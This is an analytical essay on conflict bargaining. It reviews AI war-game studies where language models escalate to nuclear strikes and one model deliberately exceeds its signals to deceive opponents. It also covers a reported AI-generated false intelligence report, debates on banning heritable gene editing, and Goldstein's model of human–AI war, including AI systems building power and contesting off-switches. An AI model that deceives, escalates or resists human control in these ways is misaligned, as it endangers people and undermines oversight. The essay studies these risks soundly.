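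One scenario was a race for mineral deposits in which the winner would take everything after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives one reason to expect deadlines to increase escalation, since a player who defects on the last turn cannot be punished in a later round. But Payne warns that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, leaders learned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they learned that defeat would end the nation's independence. A model might have escalated just as much with the same briefing and no time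 limit.

### Threats, credibility and concessions

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 77 (27 percent) were followed by the opponent stepping down on the next turn. After the rest, the opponent held steady or escalated. Opponents stepped down after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes warnings. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 out of 28) in another. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use, which makes nuclear strikes look more effective than they were.

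These numbers are weak evidence about deterrence, because Payne counts a threat as a failure if the rival held steady, even if the threat deterred it from escalating. The numbers do show that threats rarely made an opponent back down from what it was already doing. Strategists call forcing an opponent to back down compellence, and they generally regard it as harder than deterrence.

Payne also found that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, though rivals who believe each other's threats are usually expected to be careful. He bases this finding on the three games in which a model played itself.

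| Model playing itself | Credibility on both sides | Deadline in the scenario | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | No | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | No | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Yes | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game supports him, but the GPT-5.2 game had equally high credibility and was the most peaceful. Players moved to the nuclear rungs fastest in the game with the lowest credibility. Three games cannot establish a general rule, but they show that it matters what a player is credible about. GPT-5.2's opponents expected it to hold back, and in open-ended games they took advantage of this.

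No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9 percent. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The scoring may be a simpler explanation. A game could end with a decisive lead, a surrender, attacks on cities by both sides at once, or the turn limit, but not with an agreed division of the territory. One option included proposing a ceasefire, but a side that chose it would lose ground to any opponent still fighting. Whatever one side gained, the other lost, and dead soldiers and ruined cities did not count in the final score. Without those losses, Fearon's bargaining range disappears, so there was no settlement that both sides could prefer to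 fighting on.

The scoring did not force any player to use nuclear weapons, though. GPT-5.2 played itself under the same rules for 40 turns without a strike, and it often wrote that avoiding nuclear war was one of its aims. A player with aims besides the score can have reasons for restraint that the rules don't provide.

### Why good forecasts did not bring peace

Claude predicted its opponents most accurately. Its forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the ladder, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. It also reached 450 most often. Knowing what a rival would accept didn't help in Payne's game, because players had nothing to offer. A player who expected its opponent to stop at 80 gained territory by going higher.

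Claude also used its understanding of opponents to mislead them. Its actions below 200 on the ladder matched its signals 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Between 200 and 500, its actions exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their record of past moves but did not adjust to it.

Other failures came from forecasts that had been right until the situation changed. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding a real attack, but still forecast only another threat.

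The models also misread each other's reasons. When Claude went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement, although Claude was doing it on purpose. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents treated them as deliberate aggression. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions invited the models to consider doing so. The opponent would have had no way to check such a claim, and a deliberate attacker could have made the same excuse.

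### Whether the models or the game caused the escalation

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings. Claude and GPT-5.2, for example, met only three times with a deadline and three times without one. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a newsletter post, points out that a newer Claude was available before the versions of GPT and Gemini that Payne used. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may behave differently. The post also objects that the models were simply following the rules of a zero-sum game.

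Language models had also escalated conflicts in earlier war games. In a study described in a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Rivera and colleagues had eight "nation agents" interact, all run by the same model. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and several tended to escalate. Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better in the same game. But he cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. That comparison used older models, whose choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

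Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

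A later war game suggests that escalation depends on the game's rules instead. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely rather than choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In another version, the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

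League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, did not strictly replicate Payne's study. They ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the way players chose their moves. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running a single model through a few hundred games, changing one feature at a time.

Neither explanation covers all the evidence. League and Dawson's models did not escalate from the start, as they should have if reading about nuclear strategy were enough to make them do so. GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved differently in Payne's open-ended games, so the rules alone can't explain escalation either. Models also imitated what they had read in League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems likely that a demanding goal brings out aggressive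 patterns that a model has learned, and that some models have learned them more strongly than others.

These results are harder to apply to an actual crisis because nothing real is at stake in a simulation. Human war games have a similar problem. League and Dawson note that such games push players towards action more strongly than real life does. If a model's goal matters as much as their third test suggests, a government could turn a cautious model into a dangerous adviser by asking it how to win.

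### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an intelligence report prepared with AI had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN based the story on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts an incident described by CNN's sources. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

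The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board it and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had prepared it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

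Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the original intelligence on the cargo, responded to CNN's questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reported that neither had issued an official statement. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* said Engadget had asked the Defense Department for comment and was awaiting a reply. These outlets all rely on CNN's account of the incident, so they do not independently confirm it. CNN's sources agree about the aircraft and the boarding party, which makes the account more credible, but the claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest rather than force.

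Fearon's account of private information helps explain why the error would have been hard to correct once the operation began. China could have said that the cargo was harmless, but it would have said the same if the ship had been carrying nuclear components, so American officials would have learned little from a denial. A search could have revealed the error, but only after the boarding.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a report in the usual format looked as if it had passed the usual checks. Readers would have questioned an analyst's rough notes from a chatbot. Experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying their output.

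### Escalating machines and misled people

Payne's simulation and the ship incident illustrate different dangers. A model's tendency to escalate can start a war only if people give it control of weapons or follow its advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over the decision to launch. Its greater concern is that AI will lead humans into war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The chatbot that misidentified the cargo was dangerous, even without aggressive goals or authority over anyone, because it was wrong about a fact that mattered to commanders.

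Even rare errors like this can cause trouble if enough people use the tools. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. If they produced a million AI-assisted reports a year, one in 10,000 contained an error this serious, and reviewers caught 99 percent of those errors, one false report would still get through each year.

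Keeping a human in charge is the usual safeguard against machines that escalate, but it protects less against false information, because the human may make a sensible decision based on something untrue. People may also trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports experimental evidence of this bias. Participants faced a crisis like the one in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

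The two dangers could also combine if a model gave advice based on another model's mistake. Payne's scenario about an imminent enemy attack shows how differently models might respond. Gemini treated the warning as true and attacked its opponent's cities by turn 4. Claude noted that the intelligence was only of moderate confidence, with significant gaps, and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude first returned its forces to their original positions, although it later escalated and won. The American officials also asked how reliable their intelligence was, and did so just in time.

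Competition between rivals could leave less time to ask whether a report is false. The Pentagon wants AI partly to make decisions faster and partly because it fears falling behind China. If China speeds up in response, each side will have less time to check its own reports and more reason to worry that the other has not checked either.

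## The 2002 proposal to ban inheritable human enhancement

Rivals could become different from each other by changing their children's genes as well as by using machines. If doctors change the genes of an early embryo, the person who develops from it carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the health law specialists Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) feared that such changes would eventually split humanity into two groups, each with reason to destroy the other, and proposed a treaty to prevent this.

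### The argument from genocide

Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human rights depend on people recognising that they all belong to one species.
2. If scientists learned to make inheritable improvements, parents would buy them to give their children an advantage. The biologist Lee Silver, whose prediction they use, expects humanity to divide into the "GenRich" and the "naturals".
3. The enhanced would probably see everyone else as inferior, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans would see the enhanced as a threat and might kill them first.
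4. Experiments that could lead to such a war are potential weapons of mass destruction, so they concern every country.
5. National bans cannot stop them, because scientists can move. When American politicians threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project in Japan.

Equal access to the improvements might prevent the split, but Annas and colleagues call such access "pie in the sky". They estimated that fewer than one person in ten had access to modern medical care at the time.

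The prediction of a first strike resembles Fearon's story of the gunslingers, but fear and contempt alone would not cause one. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a stable division exists as long as striking first adds no more than 10 points to either side's expected gain. Ordinary humans would have to believe a surprise attack would gain them more than that, or expect the enhanced to become so strong that they could not be held to any promise. Annas and colleagues do not argue for either condition, relying instead on the long history of people using their differences to justify killing each other.

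They also had reasons for a ban that did not depend on war. They thought the danger to the children would justify the treaty by itself, and that no scientist or company had the right to redesign the species without everyone else's consent.

### What the treaty would have prohibited

The draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species" has six articles. The first would have required each country to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with embryos, eggs or sperm that carried an intentional inheritable change. The second would have done the same for cloning. Countries would also have had to supervise fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and set up a joint conference and secretariat. No country could have joined while opting out of part of the treaty. The last article defines the technical terms.

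The definitions mattered because vague laws had already failed. British politicians believed their 1990 law on embryos covered cloning until a court ruled in November 2001 that it did not. Parliament passed a new law two weeks later, and a higher court then reversed the ruling.

Annas and colleagues left most of the enforcement for later negotiation. They wanted a monitoring body that would publicly denounce violators. They also wanted countries to recognise two new international crimes, starting a pregnancy with a clone and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They hoped the International Criminal Court would try these crimes but doubted that it could do so soon.

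The treaty would have banned inheritable cures as well as enhancements. Parents could not have removed a gene for sickle cell disease or added one for a better memory. But it would have allowed other kinds of enhancement, including drugs, brain implants and changes to an adult's genes that children do not inherit. A group could therefore have used implants to become far more capable than its neighbours, who would have had the same reason to fear it as if its advantages were inheritable.

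### Equality without equal abilities

Bostrom (2005) points out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that peaceful societies already include people of very unequal strength, health and talent. Laws and institutions stop groups from enslaving or killing each other, and they do not need everyone to be equally able. For example, the tallest nine-tenths of a population do not gang up on the shortest tenth, though they could. Bostrom also denies that giving moral status to posthumans would take it away from anyone else. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it.

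He makes an exception for a being so capable that it could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. He says anyone who wanted to create one would first have to make sure it had humane inclinations. His example is a superintelligent machine, which he considers a separate problem from gradual improvements in human health and ability.

Reason's *Transhumanism*, a 2004 article by the science writer Ronald Bailey, adds that political equality never rested on biology. Slavery and tyranny were common when nobody was enhanced, and liberal societies now apply the same law to the brilliant and the stupid. Bailey also expects enhancement to reduce some inequalities. He predicts that the first enhancements will be pills that nearly everyone can take, and that gene editing will later give children advantages that luckier children already have.

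Bailey concedes that technologically superior groups usually wiped out less advanced peoples until liberal institutions restrained them. This is a large concession because such institutions are strong within some states but weak between them. The political scientist McIntosh objects that equal treatment of posthumans might work in a liberal community, but the world is not one yet.

In another reply, *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes questions whether there is a human side to defend. He accuses Annas and Andrews of "human-racism", the belief in a clear boundary around humanity that nobody may cross. He says that people with pacemakers do not think of themselves as a separate kind, and that even the boundary between humans and Neanderthals was blurred, because the two interbred. Posthumans would also be our own children and grandchildren. He expects people to divide over who gets access to enhancement,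 with enhanced and unenhanced people on both sides.

Hughes's point about families is strong, since the first enhanced people would be babies with unenhanced parents. His argument that humanity is an "imagined community", a term from Benedict Anderson's study of nationalism, is weaker. In the passage Hughes quotes, Anderson is explaining why millions of people have been willing to die for their nations, so a division between humans and posthumans could be just as imaginary and still start a war.

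### Whether the enhanced would accept equality

Bailey was answering the political scientist Fukuyama, who asks in *Transhumanism* what rights enhanced people would claim and what rights everyone else would keep. Fukuyama gives a fuller answer in Reason's *Nietzschean Endgame*, a reply to Gregory Stock, an advocate of enhancement. He argues that people believe in universal equality partly on faith, but also because the evidence supports it. North Americans in 1776 denied political rights to women and black people because they supposedly lacked some essential ability, and showing that this was false helped discredit the exclusion. If enhanced people really were more able, they could cite the evidence to demand superior rights.

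Bailey has the better argument where institutions are well established. A professor of mathematics who reasons far better than most voters still has only one vote. But if the enhanced gained control of a country's courts and legislature, they could rewrite the law without persuading the rest of the population.

Fukuyama also asks what would happen to international conflict if hostile societies saw each other as "not fully human." None of the appeals to equality before the law resolves this question, because rival states share no law strong enough to protect the weaker one.

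### Two camps or a continuum

Annas and colleagues expect two groups, the enhanced and the unenhanced. Bostrom thinks a continuum is much more likely, with people who have different modifications overlapping with people who have none. The amount of overlap would depend on how well enhancement works. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If enhancement raises the average by one standard deviation, which is 15 points on an IQ test, a random unenhanced person will still outscore a random enhanced one about 24 percent of the time. If it raises the average by four standard deviations, this will happen only about 0.2 percent of the time.

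Even a gap that large would not make enhanced humans a separate species. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, notes that two humans differ at about 3 million places in their DNA, and that a human and a Neanderthal differed at about three times as many. She thinks enhancement is very unlikely to produce a difference of even 6 million.

New species can also form when two populations stop breeding with each other. A new line of finches formed this way on the Galápagos islands within two generations, because the hybrids had large beaks and did not attract local mates. Kornienko accepts that enhanced people might similarly lose interest in unenhanced partners, but doubts that they would avoid all mixed marriages unless a totalitarian state forced them to. Scientists might be able to make the two groups infertile with each other, but parents would have no reason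 to want this. Parents would also want different traits for their children, such as musical talent, athletic strength or kindness, so the enhanced would not all share one set of traits.

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, thinks radical changes, such as adding genes from other animals, could lead to a posthuman species in the very long term. He agrees that humans and posthumans would have to become unable to interbreed. Kornienko objects that he does not show how this could happen, and her doubts seem justified for the next few centuries.

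War does not require two species, however. Kornienko admits that the public might see the enhanced as a different kind of people, much as racists have invented biological divisions. She doubts that the enhanced would organise against everyone else, since mathematicians and professional basketball players are far above average in some respects and have not formed supremacist movements. But neither group has a government or an army, and unlike the enhanced, neither has faced a proposed treaty to prevent its members from being born.

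Even if people within each country varied along a continuum, countries could differ sharply from one another. If one government gave every child the same enhancement and its neighbour banned it, the difference would follow the border between two states with armies.

### Fear of falling behind

McIntosh argues that each rival state is unsure whether the others will enhance their people, so each has reason to act as if they will. He thinks this makes it "virtually certain" that attempts at regulation will fail. Regulation also faces pressure from people who enjoy overcoming their limits and companies that can profit from helping them. He compares a ban to the American "war on drugs", which drove drug use underground, and compares countries with lax rules to tax havens. Annas and colleagues report a similar objection from Stock, who thinks every nation would have an economic incentive to break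 the treaty and capture the market.

McIntosh also expects countries to disagree about what an improvement is. Countries already design weapons in different styles, and he thinks they would do the same with people. A dictator would choose different traits for his subjects than they would choose for themselves, and a fundamentalist society would have different ideals from a liberal one. He calls the possible result a "clash of genomes". Sex selection by parents, the simplest technique, has already changed the ratio of men to women in some places.

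Different ideals would make bargaining harder too. Judging whether a population with better memories would defeat one that needs less sleep is much harder than counting a rival's missiles. If each side overrated its own enhancements, they could demand too much to agree on a settlement. Very capable rivals might also fight by deception, McIntosh adds, causing what looked like an economic collapse or a natural disaster, so governments could never be sure they were at peace.

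Whether fear of falling behind defeats a ban depends partly on how long a cheat can stay ahead. Obeying the ban is like cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a state which enhances its people secretly gets the temptation payoff *T* every year for *k* years. Its rival then notices and catches up, and both get the lower payoff *P* from then on. If both had obeyed, each would have received *R* every year. Obeying pays at least as well as cheating if

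δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where δ is now the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. With *T* = 80, *R* = 48 and *P* = 25, the right-hand side is about 0.58. If δ is 0.95, obeying pays as long as the cheat's lead would last no more than ten years. With a lead of eleven years, cheating pays.

By this measure, inheritable enhancement may be easier to control than McIntosh suggests. Edited children take years to grow up, so a rival that discovers the programme after five years can start its own and be only five years behind. The rival would get much less warning of a drug or implant for adults. But, like the earlier games, the calculation assumes that the cheating side cannot use its lead to conquer its rival.

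### Military research and enhanced soldiers

McIntosh's evidence that states feel this pressure comes mainly from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. In the early 2000s, one of its programmes sought drugs and training to keep soldiers mentally able to function without sleep for at least 96 hours, and potentially more than 168. Another aimed to improve physical performance by controlling how the body uses energy, and a third to help people manage more information. Michael Goldblatt, who ran the office responsible until 2003, asked researchers to imagine soldiers who could communicate by thought alone. McIntosh wonders whether armies might go further and weaken soldiers' inhibition against killing, which could endanger other people when the soldiers came home.

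These were goals for funded research. McIntosh acknowledges that the technology was not ready for the battlefield and that many of DARPA's ideas come to nothing. He also reproduces forecasts from National Science Foundation conferences, including some for dates that have now passed. Participants expected uncrewed combat vehicles by 2020 and human bodies that were more durable, energetic and resistant to ageing by 2025. Armed drones were in use well before 2020, but no army is known to have soldiers with such bodies.

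Rivals have so far competed much more over machines than over changes to the human body. The Pentagon's plan to give its staff AI tools, partly to keep up with China, fits McIntosh's theory better than his own examples do. The plan makes the United States an AI-augmented state without changing anyone's genes.

The DARPA programmes are also only half of a security dilemma, because McIntosh gives no evidence that China or any European country responded with an enhancement programme of its own. The main enhancement he describes that is already widely used is drugs, which healthy people take to improve their mental performance. They do so mostly for private reasons, and their children do not inherit the effect.

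### The law on heritable editing

The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed was never adopted. In August 2001, France and Germany had asked the United Nations for a narrower one that would ban reproductive cloning and leave inheritable changes for a second round of talks. The United States would support it only if it also banned cloning for research. In November 2003, the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*. The committee later settled for a declaration that asks countries to prohibit cloning. The declaration is not legally binding, according to McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

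Most of the bans now in force are national. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey, covered 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited pregnancies with genetically modified embryos, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted such pregnancies. Kornienko's claim that heritable editing is banned worldwide is slightly too strong, since the other 21 countries had no such prohibition.

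Europe also has a binding treaty, the Oviedo Convention. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* counts 29 countries that the treaty bars from allowing heritable editing. A tracker by the Genetic Literacy Project lists Britain, Germany and Russia among the countries outside the treaty, partly because it restricts embryo research. Germany nonetheless has its own ban on heritable changes.

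The best-known violation happened in China. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Giving a child resistance to a virus is closer to enhancement than to curing a disease. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), the government also changed the law, and He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without the government's support. China's response in this case did not fit the prediction, which Fukuyama had taken from Stock's book, that China would charge ahead with enhancement if America and Germany held back.

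Japan strengthened its ban in July 2026, when its parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of "designer babies", as reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Japan already prohibited transferring edited embryos to the womb but had no penalty for it. Criminal penalties will apply from 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*, while laboratory research may continue under government supervision. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, called the law an important step but warned that people might go to countries with weaker rules.

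The technology is also improving. He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause large accidental changes. Hunt describes two new studies that applied base editing, a more precise method that changes a single letter of DNA at a time, to human embryos in the laboratory. Scientists still see significant obstacles to using it safely for pregnancies. Three gene and cell therapy organisations have called for a ten-year global moratorium, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*.

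Some companies hope the law will change. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the New York startup Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a conference in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed the future of reproduction, with clear interest in making children smarter and stronger as well as healthier.

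So far, the bans have held up better than McIntosh expected. Sixteen years after he wrote, governments are adding penalties, and the best-known offender went to prison. But the pressure he described has not yet arisen. Heritable editing is still dangerous, and traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and on upbringing, so a state that obeys the ban gives up very little. It would give up far more if a rival could reliably raise a generation of exceptional engineers.

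Safety is also a poor basis for a ban meant to prevent war. A Chinese guideline described in the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* would allow officials to consider clinical research once scientists had dealt with the risks and society broadly agreed. Sawai also thinks better evidence on safety could justify reviewing Japan's ban. But if the concern is genocide, the case for a ban is stronger when the technique works well, because enhanced people would then be a greater threat to everyone else. Governments may therefore relax their bans just when Annas and colleagues would most want to keep them.

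They are likely to begin with serious diseases. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) notes that two reports from the American National Academy of Sciences suggest using disease prevention as a test of what to permit. It also cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who thinks cultural differences will probably require different rules in different countries. A country that allowed editing against disease would train the doctors and build the clinics it would need for enhancement, and its rivals would find it hard to tell which it intended.

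## War between humans and AI systems that grow at different speeds

A rival country would have years to respond to a generation of gene-edited children, but AI systems could gain power much faster. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to argue that humans and AI systems might fight even if both sides were rational and would be better off at peace. He expects each side to misjudge the other's strength and doubts that humans could trust a promise from a rival that keeps getting stronger.

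His argument covers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. The danger he describes would therefore exist only during a transition period, which could be short if AI improves quickly.

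The AI systems could fight a war without a state of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and scattered AI systems could fight as guerrillas inside existing countries. Goldstein imagines that they might build a state gradually, beginning with strikes, then pooling their money to pay for research and police forces, and eventually collecting taxes.

### Judging an unfamiliar enemy

Goldstein thinks governments would find AI systems much harder to assess than human enemies, whose tanks they can count and whose performance in the last war they can look up. Developers test AI systems partly with multiple-choice questions, and there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of right answers into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from, and some familiar weapons might be useless. Nerve gas, for example, doesn't affect software. An AI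 system's plans also emerge from training rather than being written by its developers, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere.

Uncertainty about who would win does not cause war by itself, because both sides might be equally unsure and agree on the odds. Goldstein replies that humans and AI systems may interpret the same evidence differently, and that many people will refuse to take AI seriously as an opponent. If humans took A's place in the earlier example of a single prize worth 100, human leaders who were certain of victory would demand at least 90, while AI systems that knew the true odds would concede at most 70.

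Goldstein recommends better tests, war games, and research into how AI systems reach decisions. He also suggests designing the systems to analyse information as people do. Systems that learned from human writing may already do this to some extent, which would make disagreement less likely than he expects. But both sides would still have reasons to bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when neither can measure the other's strength.

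### Fighting before the balance shifts

Goldstein's other main worry is that the side that expects its relative power to decline may prefer to fight now, even if better measurement let both sides agree on who would win today and in ten years. Political scientists call this a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger.

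He explains the problem in words, as a choice between war and a bargain that two sides face twice. In a numerical example, side A is stronger now and side B is growing. They divide a prize worth 100 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round would decide who gets both prizes, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A would win with probability 0.6, so war now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B.

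If they stay at peace, B grows, and A's chance of winning a war in the second round falls to 0.1. A would then gain nothing by fighting (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so B can keep the whole second prize. The most B can offer A for peace is the whole first prize, worth 100. A expects 110 from war in the first round, so it attacks.

A binding agreement that gave A 120 and B 80 over the two rounds would leave each of them 10 better off than war. But A can get at most 100 in the first round, so B would have to hand over the other 20 in the second, when it could safely refuse. B may sincerely want to promise this, but A knows that B will later do better by breaking the promise.

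Whether A attacks depends on how far its strength will fall. If A's chance of winning in the second round is *p*, B must concede at least 100*p* − 10 in that round, or nothing if that figure is negative. With the whole first prize added, peace is worth up to 90 + 100*p* to A, which is more than 110 if *p* is above 0.2.

| A's chance of winning in round two | Least B must concede in round two | Most A can get from peace | War now is worth | Outcome |
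|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 110 | War |
| 0.2 | 10 | 110 | 110 | A is indifferent |
| 0.3 | 20 | 120 | 110 | Peace is possible |
| 0.6 | 50 | 150 | 110 | Peace is possible |

A must also be fairly strong already. If its chance of winning now were only 0.5, war would be worth 90 to A, and B could persuade A not to fight using the first prize alone. The danger is therefore greatest while the growing side is still behind.

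These figures assume that B drives the hardest possible bargain in the second round. If the two sides shared the savings from avoiding war equally, A would get 100*p* in the second round, and peace would be possible with *p* as low as 0.1. A growing power could make itself safer by convincing others that it would stay generous, but it might not keep that promise either.

A longer future makes preventive war more tempting. Suppose there are ten rounds, a war now would settle all of them, and A's chance of winning falls to 0.1 after the first round. A would do better to attack now even if its chance of winning were only 0.2, since war would be worth 190 and peace at most 180. Posthumans who expected to live for centuries might therefore fight over a decline that present-day politicians would ignore.

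### Growth in jumps and growth in secret

AI systems tend to improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but Goldstein worries especially about sudden jumps. He cites a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that language models abruptly became able to do tasks that smaller models could not do at all. Steady progress can also have sudden effects. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and an AI completes each one 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 12 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that rises to about 67 percent. AI systems that help design their successors could speed up growth further.

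According to Goldstein, Fearon argued in 1996 that rational rivals may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts gradually. Adding a third round to the example shows how a sudden shift can lead to war instead. War at the start is now worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to A. If A's chance of winning drops to 0.1 right after the first round, a war over the two remaining prizes would be worth only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 to it. Peace in the first round is then worth at most 100 + 10 = 110 to A, so A attacks at the start.

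Now suppose A's chance is still 0.5 in the second round and falls to 0.1 only in the third. A war in the second round would be worth 90 to A, so B has to concede at least 90 in that round, and it can take this from the second prize. Peace is worth up to 190 to A because A can collect concessions while it is still able to fight, even though its strength eventually falls just as far.

A jump that nobody foresees cannot cause a preventive war, because the side that falls behind finds out too late. But suspicion can cause one even if the rival isn't growing at all. In the two-round example, suppose A thinks B may have a secret programme that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1. Without a programme, A's chance stays at 0.6 and it can count on 50 in the second round. If A trusts B completely, it will accept 60 of the first prize to keep the peace. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the programme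 exists, it will want 85 to make up for the risk.

An innocent B would fight rather than give up 85 of the first prize. War is worth 70 to it, and it expects to keep only 50 of the second prize, so it will give up at most 80 of the first. A guilty B would give up 85 because it expects to take everything later, but doing so would reveal its guilt. In this example, peace with an innocent B breaks down once A puts the chance of a secret programme above 40 percent. B could open its laboratories to prove its innocence, though it might then need the kind of conditional disclosure discussed earlier to protect its other secrets.

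Some compromises would themselves shift power between the two sides. Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. Allowing a little self-improvement would weaken humans in the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI systems.

### Nations and firms on different paths

The same calculation applies to two countries, A and B. Suppose A improves its people's abilities by editing their children's genes, while B, which is weaker now, relies on AI for its research and defence. B's systems might improve every few months, but A's first edited children would not start work for twenty years. Even if A's path led to greater abilities in the end, A would first go through a long period of weakness, and it might attack B to avoid that. If it did not, B would have a reason to attack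 once it was ahead, before A's edited children grew up. When two paths differ in speed, the lead can change more than once, and each change could cause a war.

Two AI companies could face the same problem, though their war might consist of lawsuits and ruinous price cuts. Because they have courts, they could make the 120 to 80 split binding. For example, the growing company could sell shares to its rival, which would give the rival a claim on future profits that a judge would enforce.

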